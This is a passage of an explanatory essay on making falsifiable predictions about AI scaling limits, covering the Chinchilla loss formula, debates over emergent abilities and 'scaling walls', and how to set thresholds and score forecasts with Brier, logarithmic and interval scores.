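# Falsifiable predictions about the limits of AI scaling: thresholds, commitments and scoring

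## What scaling predicts, and what it would mean for scaling to stop

Scaling means training a model with more parameters, data or computation than earlier models. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that language models improve in a regular way as they grow, and developers then built larger and larger ones, expecting further gains. Others have claimed that the gains will soon stop. People often state both predictions so loosely that no result could count against them. A claim is falsifiable if the person who makes it can name, beforehand, an observation that would prove it wrong. Whether a claim about scaling is falsifiable depends on what developers scale and what they then measure.

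### What developers scale and what they measure

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers that start at random values. In each training step, the model predicts the next token of a real text, a formula scores the prediction against the actual next token, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. Nobody has to label the text, because each next token serves as the answer.

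Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the parameter count N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For the usual kind of model, C is roughly 6 × N × D. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. An older model, Gopher, had used about the same compute with four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text, and the smaller Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. So the prediction that larger models do better is different from the prediction that more compute gives better results.

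The most common measure of the result is the loss. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. This is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. These values are averaged, ideally over text that the developers held back from training, and a lower average is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Buyers and critics of AI care about the tasks, but the loss changes more regularly with scale.

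### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because a text can continue in several ways and even an ideal predictor can't always predict which one the writer chose. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The term B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, in which the network sees only D tokens and takes a limited number of learning steps. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from the data. All four are positive, so the first penalty shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows.

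A power-law term shrinks by the same proportion each time its input is multiplied by a given factor, so progress slows even when the law holds exactly. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters cuts the parameter penalty (the loss due to limited model size) from about 0.35 to 0.16. The next tenfold increase takes far more compute and cuts the penalty only to 0.07. If compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, the same constants imply that ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss (everything above the irreducible loss, E), and that halving the reducible loss takes about ninety times the compute.

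The formula also predicts a plateau when a developer increases only one input. If the amount of data is fixed, making the model larger brings the loss closer to E + B/D^b but never below it.

These results are usually plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, which hides the slowdown. A power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, appears as a straight line on such a chart, but each equal step along the bottom axis multiplies the resources used by the same factor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that OpenAI's 2020 charts, drawn this way, make a model's inaccuracy seem to fall steadily to very low levels without diminishing returns, and calls that appearance deceptive.

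### A straight line that names no ability

A model's abilities can keep growing substantially even as the reductions in its loss shrink. The essayist Gwern argues this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Gwern measures loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits, knowing which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and knowing spelling lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Later improvements are tiny. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" gains less than 0.02 bits over one that guesses. People reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the last small reductions require most of what readers would call understanding, because only rare and difficult passages still produce errors.

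That argument rests on plausibility, and it gives no way to convert a drop in loss into a gain in ability. Gwern admits this. Extending OpenAI's curve to a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute gives a loss of about 1.24, compared with about 1.73 for GPT-3. Gwern answers "I don't know" to the question of what such a model would have learned, and knew of nobody else who did.

Gwern later turned the admission into an objection, in the comments on a written debate between the researchers Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or in a jump. Another commenter had charted language models' results on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of test text, and argued that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that even a perfectly straight trend would not answer any of the questions people cared about. Extending the line gives a future loss,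 but it does not show at what loss a model can break into computers, when one will solve a given benchmark of pronoun puzzles, or which ability will come after programming.

The other commenter replied that researchers do study how loss relates to tasks, and pointed to a Google chatbot whose ratings by human judges had risen almost in step with its falling loss. The reply is fair, but it concedes that the relation has to be measured task by task. A forecast of ability then rests on two fitted curves, either of which can fail. It also matters when the forecaster picks the task because, as Yudkowsky remarked in the same comments, somebody can always draw a straight line with hindsight, once they know which graph to draw. Christiano had made a similar point to him during the debate, saying that anyone who means to claim later that events proved him right has to say something in advance about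 what he expects.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Two philosophers have made this gap between loss and ability into an argument about falsifiability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, split the idea in two. Their weak scaling hypothesis holds that loss on unseen text falls as a power law in training compute. Their strong hypothesis holds that as the loss falls, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly. (Gwern's essay uses the same two adjectives for something else: there the strong hypothesis is that simple networks become intelligent if they are made large enough, and the weak one that researchers must first find the right algorithms piece by piece.)

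They argue that the weak hypothesis is plainly falsifiable because it predicts that losses fit such a curve, with an exponent between about −0.1 and −0.35. A loss that stopped falling as compute grew would refute it. They also find the hypothesis uninteresting, since people care about loss only because they believe it correlates with ability.

The paper argues that the strong hypothesis, the one people care about, cannot be falsified. The paper takes two criteria for an emergent ability from earlier work: the ability appears sharply, going from almost nothing to near the top of the scale, and nobody can easily predict when. Because the second criterion builds unpredictability into the hypothesis, researchers have no specific result to look for. If the next model shows no new ability, a believer can wait for a larger one. The paper calls this "an empty check".

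They add that the sharpness may come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it passes about 11% of the questions. At 90% per token it passes 35%, and at 95% it passes 60%. A gradual improvement in per-token accuracy therefore produces a much steeper rise in the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute in these terms, with all-or-nothing scores that jump and underlying probabilities that change smoothly.

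The part of the argument about loss is a little hasty. A plain power law has no floor, but the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has one, E, so a loss curve that levels off close to E refutes the plain law and fits the formula. If forecasters may re-estimate E after every new model, though, they can treat almost any levelling-off as the floor. The weak hypothesis is therefore only really falsifiable if someone writes down the constants and a margin of error beforehand. It is not obviously uninteresting either, since Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves describe how engineers use loss curves to decide what to build, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss does correspond to capability as long as the training data stay the same.

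Many ordinary predictions fall between "the loss will fall" and "something surprising will emerge". A hypothetical example is that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will answer at least 80% of the questions on a named benchmark. This prediction concerns ability, or at least performance, and it can fail. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin could reply that it is no longer the strong hypothesis, because it predicts what that hypothesis calls unpredictable. They would be right, and they ask for exactly such predictions, published before the experiment. But then their result is more about a definition than about scaling. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work in which emergent abilities were harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable, which makes unpredictability a matter of degree.

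A forecaster can make a falsifiable prediction without saying which abilities will emerge. For example, they could list a hundred tasks on which today's models do no better than chance, and predict that a model with a hundred times the compute will exceed 50% on at least ten of them. The prediction would fail if the model exceeded 50% on only nine. The strong hypothesis doesn't specify how much compute is needed, which tasks to test or how many must improve, but a believer could supply all three.

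One of their objections still applies after this repair, namely that a test built for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is the reason for thinking that the tests measure a common faculty. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no such reason for the IQ scores that journalists have given to language models. So a prediction of a benchmark score is only about the score, and concluding that the model can reason requires a separate argument.

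### Six meanings of "scaling breaks down"

People who predict the end of scaling are no more exact. In late 2024, news outlets reported that new models at the leading companies were improving less than the companies had hoped. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "There is no wall", which Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* calls cryptic. It was unclear what would have counted as a wall. *Leon Lang's Shortform* (Lang, 2022), a page of short LessWrong posts that Lang was still adding to after those reports, lists six claims that people make when they say "scaling breaks down". The evidence needed to confirm them differs greatly from one claim to another.

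One way scaling could stop is for the loss curve to bend, meaning that the reducible loss (total loss minus the irreducible loss, E) no longer follows a straight line on logarithmic scales. To show this, a laboratory would fit the line on smaller runs, freeze it, and find that well-tuned larger runs on the same kind of data land above it by more than a stated margin. However, underestimating E can also make the line seem to flatten. If the true reducible loss is 0.10 and the estimate of E is 0.05 too low, the plot shows 0.15, and the distortion grows as the true reducible loss shrinks. Lang had wondered whether claims of bending came from charts that didn't subtract the irreducible loss. Gwern replied that scaling fits normally account for it, that an error in the estimate could as easily make later models look too good, and that a bend often means only that the training was badly tuned.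 Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen slight curvature in their own results. They left it out of their analysis, but noted that it might mean that even smaller models are best for very large amounts of compute.

Scaling could also stop in the sense that loss keeps falling as predicted but the models get no better at tasks. The evidence would be a series of models with steadily lower loss and flat scores on tests that give partial credit and still leave room to improve. The set of tests has to be broad, because it is common for a single benchmark not to improve as expected. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of the cases they examined.

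A third possibility is that performance on tasks improves, but too slowly to justify the expense. This would mean that the gain from a larger training run is worth less than the gain from spending the same money on something else. Scores alone can't establish this, because someone has to estimate the monetary value of both gains. Outsiders rarely see those figures, and a company moving its budget elsewhere is only indirect evidence.

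Lang's fourth claim adds to any of these claims the condition that better data did not help, whether developers used text written by other models or text of higher quality. The test is to run training twice with equal compute and different data, and check whether both runs show the same shortfall. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different training data can give different task results for the same compute, so failure with one mixture is only weak evidence that another would fail. The claim therefore needs a list of the mixtures tried. It also needs a common text on which to compare losses, since changing the data changes E.

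A much broader claim is that no kind of model gains from scale in any reasonable sense. Lang names ordinary pretrained models, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (which work through a problem at length before answering), and agents that operate a computer. One good counterexample would refute this claim, and only a failed scale-up of every kind of model would support it. The claim also needs a number to define "reasonable".

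The last claim is that nothing developers can scale up in the next two or three years will succeed well enough to justify the next round of computing clusters, at around $100 billion. This specifies a period and a price, but whether companies order such clusters in that period wouldn't settle the claim, because their reasons would still be open to dispute. A company might hold back because it lacks electricity, or go ahead on hope alone.

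Some disagreements about whether scaling has hit a wall are between people discussing different claims on this list. Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that there was a wall in the narrow sense that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but not in a broader sense, because developers could now also scale the compute that a model uses while answering. Clark was conceding something close to the third claim and denying the fifth. A reader of Lang's post made the related point that the news reports established that the gains had disappointed, but not which of the six was the cause.

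Another reader, who writes as Noosphere89, ranked the six failures by how much damage each would do to the thesis that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important work. He thought the last three on the list would refute it, and he ranked slow improvement next, then stalled tasks, then a bent loss curve. If he is right, a bent loss curve, the only failure that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider easy to test for, would matter least.

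Lang aimed his list at sceptics. A reader called Lorec thought the demand was fair, but replied that people who claim "scaling works" should be just as precise, even where that is inconvenient for those who worry about AI and find talk of a wall too comforting. Optimists can commit to a counterpart for each of the six items. For example, they can predict that the next run with ten times the compute will land within a stated distance of the old loss line, that a named set of scores will rise by a stated number of points, or that a cluster of a given price will be on order by a given year. In a 2020 essay, Gwern asked sceptics, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" Gwern also wrote there that he knew of nobody who had predicted, in figures, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at the size where they did.

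## How to write and score a prediction that can fail

Gwern asked sceptics for a specific task and a specific number, but a forecaster who gives only those two can still deny that the prediction failed. Suppose someone predicts that language models will correctly answer 80% of the questions on a named benchmark, and the next model answers 74%. The forecaster can reply that they meant a larger model, next year's model, or the same model with a calculator. A commitment is a prediction published before the outcome, together with a number that would count as failure. To prevent such replies, a commitment has to specify the quantity, the failure threshold, the scale of the model, the date, the test procedure, the judge and a probability.

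### The parts of a commitment

A prediction should name a quantity that two people could measure independently and get the same figure. Even a parameter count can fail that test. A dense model uses all its parameters on every input, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them. In 2022, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, the largest dense language models had just over 500 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model called Switch Transformer already had 1.7 trillion. A prediction made then that nobody would build a trillion-parameter model before 2023 was therefore either fairly safe or already false, depending on whether mixture-of-experts models counted.

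Smaller ambiguities matter when a result is close to the threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues count embeddings (the numbers that represent each token inside the model) as parameters, whereas *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) leaves them out. Gopher's training took 5.76 × 10²³ or 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP depending on how operations are counted, a difference of 9%.

The definition also has to rule out trivial ways of reaching the number. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. One of its markets, *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), concerned models whose parameters anyone can download. Its author specified total parameters, which settles how to count mixture-of-experts models, and named the record holder on the day the market opened, Moonshot's Kimi K2 with 1 trillion. The author also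 excluded "exceedingly large but useless models", such as an uploaded file of 100 trillion random numbers. Without that clause, anybody with enough storage could have decided the market. The requirement that a model be "pretty good" is still a weakness, because somebody has to judge it.

The prediction "progress will slow" has no failure threshold, meaning a value at or beyond which the forecaster agrees the prediction was wrong. A good threshold allows for noise. If a benchmark has 100 questions and a model's true success rate is 80%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 4 points, so a score of 78% is weak evidence against a forecast of 80%. The forecaster can choose a longer test, set the threshold lower, or keep it at 80% and state a lower probability of reaching it.

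A forecaster should state the model's scale, giving the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately. Otherwise, believers in scaling can always wait for a bigger model, and sceptics can cite the failure of a small one. "Compute-optimal" is too vague. For a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters, one method used by Hoffmann and colleagues gives 26.5 trillion training tokens and another gives 94.1 trillion.

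The Manifold market also shows how much a date can matter. In November 2025, traders gave a 54% chance that the largest open-weight model would have at least 2.5 trillion parameters before July 2026. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, in the middle of July, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. The previous record was 1.6 trillion, according to *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网). The announcement therefore came about two weeks after the deadline, and Moonshot still hadn't released the full weights as of 17 July, according to 崔 (2026), in *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. A commitment needs to specify which event its date refers to, such as the announcement, the release of the weights or the completion of a test.

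The test procedure covers the harness (the software, tools and rules through which a model takes a test) and the number of attempts. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, so the same model could miss or pass a 50% threshold depending on how many attempts are allowed. The rules reproduced in Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by June 30?* are more careful than most. They specify one public leaderboard, the tab to read, and whether a setting called "style control" is on. A tie for first place counts, and the market stays open if the site goes down temporarily. If the site disappears for good, the judge can use "another credible source", but the rules don't specify which.

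Vague rules give most of the power to the person who applies them. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* requires an open model to outperform Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "on standard benchmarks". The judge may draw on several leaderboards and specialised tests, and superiority in one major category is enough, so an open model could trail in nearly everything else and still qualify. A forecaster should name in advance a judge with nothing to gain from either result, and a replacement in case that judge withdraws.

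The last part of the prediction is its probability. Two people may both say they "expect" a model to meet a threshold when one puts the chance at 55% and the other at 99%. If the model misses, the second person made a much larger mistake, but nobody can show this unless both wrote down their numbers.

### If nobody builds the model

Most predictions about scaling are conditional: if somebody builds a model of a certain size, it will reach a certain result. The forecaster must specify how to score the prediction if nobody does, because a later reader can't work out the rule from the probability alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that somebody will build the model by the deadline, and a 90% chance that the model, once built, will meet the threshold. If an unbuilt model makes the prediction void, the forecaster should state 90%. If an unbuilt model counts as a failure, the figure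 should be 45%, because the model must be built and also meet the threshold. Under a strictly logical reading, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so an unbuilt model counts as a success and the figure should be 95%.

Voiding the prediction if nobody meets its condition is usually the best rule, because it separates a belief about how models behave from a belief about what companies will pay for. But it also lets people look bold at no risk, since a sceptic can predict failure, or an optimist success, at a size that no company will reach for decades. Forecasters can address this by also publishing and scoring a forecast of whether somebody will meet the condition by a stated date.

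Voiding can also favour optimists. A company that sees a poor loss halfway through training may abandon the run, so the models that reach the stated size will tend to be those that did well. To limit this bias, the commitment can count an abandoned run as a failure if the developer admits stopping it because of poor results, though this misses runs that nobody outside the company hears about.

Developers rarely build exactly the model that a prediction describes. A forecaster who relies on a formula can allow for this by committing to the formula plus a margin, which gives a threshold for any model size within a stated range.

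### A worked example: a threshold for loss

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues makes such a commitment possible. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

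Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes 100 times the compute. The parameter penalty falls to 0.038 and the data penalty to 0.086, so the predicted loss is about 1.81.

Now take a rival who holds that loss on this kind of text levels off near 1.90, however large the model. The rival accepts the value of 1.94 for the existing model, so the two views only come apart at the larger scale. A failure threshold of 1.85 lies between their predictions. A written commitment could read:

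> This prediction applies if, by 31 December 2028, somebody trains a dense model with 600 to 800 billion parameters, including embeddings, on 12 to 16 trillion tokens of text of the same kind as Chinchilla's, using no document twice. The first such model will have an average loss of at most 1.85 per token on a named file of unseen text, with a named tokenizer. A higher loss counts as failure. A named university group runs the test. The prediction is void if nobody trains such a model or if its developer refuses the test. The prediction has a probability of 91%.

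Across those ranges of size, the formula's prediction varies only between 1.81 and 1.82. The clause about repeated documents matters because the formula assumes fresh text. Chinchilla's training run already went through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times and through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Training on 14 trillion tokens with the same mixture would take about 12 passes through those web pages and 34 through Wikipedia. The developer would have to find new text, and the judge would have to decide whether it was the same kind.

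The prediction also has to name the test file. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web pages. The fitted constants give a loss of about 2.02 for a model of Chinchilla's size and 1.94 for one with 100 times the compute. So a loss of 1.94 could describe the existing model on one kind of text or the far larger model on another. The loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, because longer pieces leave more to guess in each one. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with another company's model, they reported bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is cut.

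### What a pass or a miss would show

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one view divided by its probability under the other. It measures how strongly the result should shift someone's opinion between them. Calculating it requires specifying how far the loss might be from each view's central prediction. We assume a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both views.

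| Threshold | Chance of meeting it if the formula is right (1.81) | Chance of meeting it if loss levels off (1.90) | Likelihood ratio if the model meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 2% | under 0.01% | very large, but neither side expects it |
| 1.85 | 91% | 5% | 19 to 1 for the formula |
| 1.95 | over 99.99% | 95% | 1.05 to 1 for the formula |

If the model misses 1.85, the ratio is about 10 to 1 in favour of the plateau. Someone who initially gives the formula a 41% chance and the plateau 59% should raise their confidence in the formula to about 93% after a pass at 1.85, or lower it to about 6% after a miss.

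A pass at 1.95 should move the same person from 41% to 42%, because both views made a pass likely. A miss would be very surprising on either view, and the sensible reaction would be to look for a fault in the training run. An optimist who chooses 1.95 has picked a threshold that even the rival expects the model to meet. A sceptic who predicts that the model won't get below 1.75 does the same thing, because the formula also predicts that it won't.

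The judge should publish the loss as well as the verdict. Losses of 1.84 and 1.80 both pass, but under the assumptions above, 1.84 favours the formula by only 4.5 to 1 and 1.80 favours it by about 245 to 1. The two sides could also agree to call any result between 1.84 and 1.87 a draw, because no value in that band favours either view by more than about 4.5 to 1.

The example has a serious problem because the published constants are inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training results from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the published version fits those results poorly, partly because the original authors had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. The original fitting program had also stopped too early, which one of those authors confirmed. The stated uncertainty was far too small, and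 Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the uncertainty from its own reading of the original paper's charts, but supported the main finding that parameters and data should grow together.

The new constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, with exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658) give a loss of about 1.97 for a model of Chinchilla's size and 1.89 for the larger one. If they are right, the larger model has an 89% chance of missing 1.85, with the same margin of error, even though the scaling law holds. A predicted loss of 1.89 is almost impossible to tell from a plateau at 1.90. Under the new constants, loss only falls to 1.85 at around 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

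A miss at 1.85 would therefore count against the published constants but leave open whether loss follows some other power law. Whoever makes the commitment has to specify whether it tests those constants or power laws in general. Someone defending power laws in general should use the best available fit, include its uncertainty in the prediction (Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on E alone), and choose a scale at which the rival view still gives a clearly different number.

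### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score, in the form where lower is better, is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here are both scores for three forecasts that a model will meet a threshold:

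| Forecast | Brier, if missed | Logarithmic, if missed | Brier, if met | Logarithmic, if met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Authors define these scores differently. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, and add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes. The missed 90% forecast then gets −1.62 instead of 0.81. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower scores as better. Anyone who publishes a score should say which version they used.

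Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, with higher being better. Someone who believes that a model has a 40% chance of meeting a threshold would expect 0.52 from saying 40%, but 0.60 from saying 0%. The rule would pay them to exaggerate. With the Brier score, someone who believes p and says q has an expected score of

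$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the squared term is smallest when q equals p.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat near-certainty. If the event fails to happen, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 0.02 to the Brier score but 2.3 to the logarithmic score. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score. The forecasting website Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. That sensitivity suits claims about scaling, since people on both sides often claim certainty. However, Metaculus also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

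Gneiting and Raftery point out that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the result. In the loss example, believers in the formula gave a 9% chance to a miss at 1.85, and believers in the plateau gave it 95%. After a miss, their scores are 2.40 and 0.05. The difference is 2.35, and e^2.35 is about 10, the likelihood ratio found above.

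A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Perfectly calibrated forecasters who say 90% will still be wrong one time in ten and get a Brier score of 0.81 when they are. Over many such forecasts, their average should approach 0.09. An average also depends on how hard the questions were. Someone who only predicts that next year's best model will beat this year's can build an excellent record without knowing much. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions. A constant forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25, is a useful minimum standard. For questions about scaling, a simple extension of the existing trend is a tougher one.

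### Scoring a range

Many predictions about scaling are ranges: a benchmark score between 50% and 70%, say, with 80% confidence. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score for these. If the range runs from l to u, the outcome is y, and the range should miss with probability α, the score in its lower-is-better form is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\ \text{if } y<l, \qquad (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\ \text{if } y>u$$

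and simply u − l if the outcome falls inside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. If the range is 50 to 70 and the model scores 76, the width contributes 20 and the miss of 6 points contributes 60, so the interval score is 80. If the model had scored 60, the interval score would have been 20.

A forecast of 40 to 80 would have scored 40 whether the outcome was 60 or 76. A forecast of 58 to 62 would have scored 4 if the outcome was 60, but 144 if it was 76. A forecast of 0 to 100 commits to nothing and always scores 100, which is worse than the 50 to 70 forecast scored even when it missed.

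The factor of 10 gives forecasters a reason to report both ends of the range honestly. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but it removes 10 from the penalty for missing if the outcome lies well above the range. The change therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of an outcome above the range is more than 10%. The best upper end leaves a 10% chance of an outcome above it, and by the same reasoning the best lower end leaves a 10% chance of one below it.

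Counting how often a forecaster's ranges contain the outcome is a poor substitute for the interval score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated three ways of producing 95% ranges, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three captured the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest average range still had a worse interval score than the method based on the true distribution, because its ranges were narrowest when the outcome was hardest to predict.

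For quantities that grow by large factors, the forecaster should score the logarithm. For example, an 80% range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for training compute has a width of 1 on a base-10 log scale. An outcome of twice the upper end misses the range by 0.30 and scores about 4, as does an outcome of half the lower end. In raw FLOP, the high miss would be twenty times as large as the low one, so the score would mostly measure whether the forecaster had guessed too low.

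A forecaster can also give several ranges for the same quantity. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes how organisers planned to score COVID-19 forecasts using eleven ranges, from 10% to 98% confidence, and a central estimate. This still scores one forecast of one number, but several ranges show more of what the forecaster thought than a single range does.

### Forecasts that change

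A question about scaling can stay open for years, and forecasters may reasonably change their minds in that time. A time-averaged Brier score accounts for this by weighting each forecast by how long it stood. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model will reach a threshold within 100 days, then reads a discouraging report after 60 days and says 40% for the remaining 40. The model misses the threshold. The original forecast alone would score 0.81 and the final one 0.16, while the time-averaged score is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.55. Had the forecaster changed their mind after 20 days, the average would have improved to 0.29, because the better forecast would have counted for 80 days instead of 40.

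Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains how the site applies this idea. A forecast stands until its author changes it. The site converts the logarithmic score to a scale on which 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, predicts 40% on the second and 70% on the third, makes no change on the fourth, and predicts 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27.

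Scoring the silent first day as zero works because zero means "no better than chance" on that scale. On the Brier scale zero is a perfect score, so entering it for the days before a person's first forecast would reward staying silent. Anyone who averages Brier scores over time should enter 0.25 for those days instead.

Questions that can end early need a further rule. "Will any model reach this score by the end of 2028?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can only resolve no at the end. Suppose the question lasts two years, and a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of success at the end of the first year and no chance after that. If the scorer averages only over the days before resolution, an early yes gives the first-year forecast full weight, while a no gives it half weight. The forecaster's best first-year answer is then 67%, although they believe 50%. Metaculus instead averages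 over the full planned length of the question, scoring the days after an early resolution as zero. This restores 50% as the best answer, but it can also give a small score to someone who was right from the start.

The same asymmetry distorts any record compiled before all the questions have closed. Suppose ten of twenty "by 2030" predictions will eventually come true. In 2028 perhaps five have resolved, all of them yes, because none could yet have resolved no. Optimists therefore look better in 2028 than they will in 2030. A fair interim record lists the fifteen open questions separately, without counting them as successes or failures.

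Time-averaging is useful to people who consult a forecast while the question is still open, and Metaculus chose it to encourage updating. It is less suitable for deciding whether somebody foresaw a result. For a public commitment about scaling, the score of the forecast on the day of publication is more informative. Metaculus calls a score taken at one specified moment a "spot" score. Later revisions can be scored separately.

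### Questions that move together

The Manifold market on the largest open-weight model was a set of questions about increasing parameter counts. In November 2025, traders gave an 82% chance to at least 1.5 trillion parameters, 65% to 2 trillion, 54% to 2.5 trillion, and so on down to 21% for 5 trillion. All eight open questions resolve on the same number, the parameter count of the largest model.

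If the record at the deadline was 1.6 trillion, the 1.5-trillion prediction came true and the other seven failed, which gives the eight prices an average Brier score of 0.17. If Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in June, two more predictions would have come true and the average would have been 0.12. That difference comes from one company's release date, so it isn't evidence about the traders' skill.

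A ladder of thresholds is still a good way to write down a forecast of one uncertain number, but it is a mistake to count each threshold as a separate success. Gneiting and Raftery describe the limiting case, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold to give the whole forecast a single score.

Most sets of questions about scaling have the same problem in a less obvious form. Twenty questions about twenty benchmarks may all depend on how good the next models from three or four companies are. A shortage of chips would delay all of the improvements together. Statisticians have a simple formula for this: if n questions all have the same correlation r between their scores, they carry about as much information as

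$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With twenty questions and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 1.2. Even with a correlation of 0.2 it is only about 4.

The error from treating related results as independent grows quickly as people combine more of them. Suppose each of ten results favours faster progress by 3 to 1. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten followed from the release of one unexpectedly good model, the combined ratio would still be about 3 to 1.

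Metaculus usually gives a question less weight in a tournament when it is highly correlated with others. People who write their own commitments can group questions by what would decide them and count each group once. They can also look for questions that might resolve differently from one another. For example, they could forecast that loss will follow the fitted curve, that scores on a hard benchmark will stay flat, and that companies will keep paying for larger training runs. These forecasts could succeed or fail in almost any combination.

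## Predictions of loss for models not yet trained

Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large training run, so they try to predict its final loss before they start. They train many small models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the size of the large model. This method has produced many numerical predictions about scaling. It also led to what appears to be the earliest numerical limit, which OpenAI researchers derived in 2020 from a conflict between two of their formulas.

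### Extending a curve from small runs

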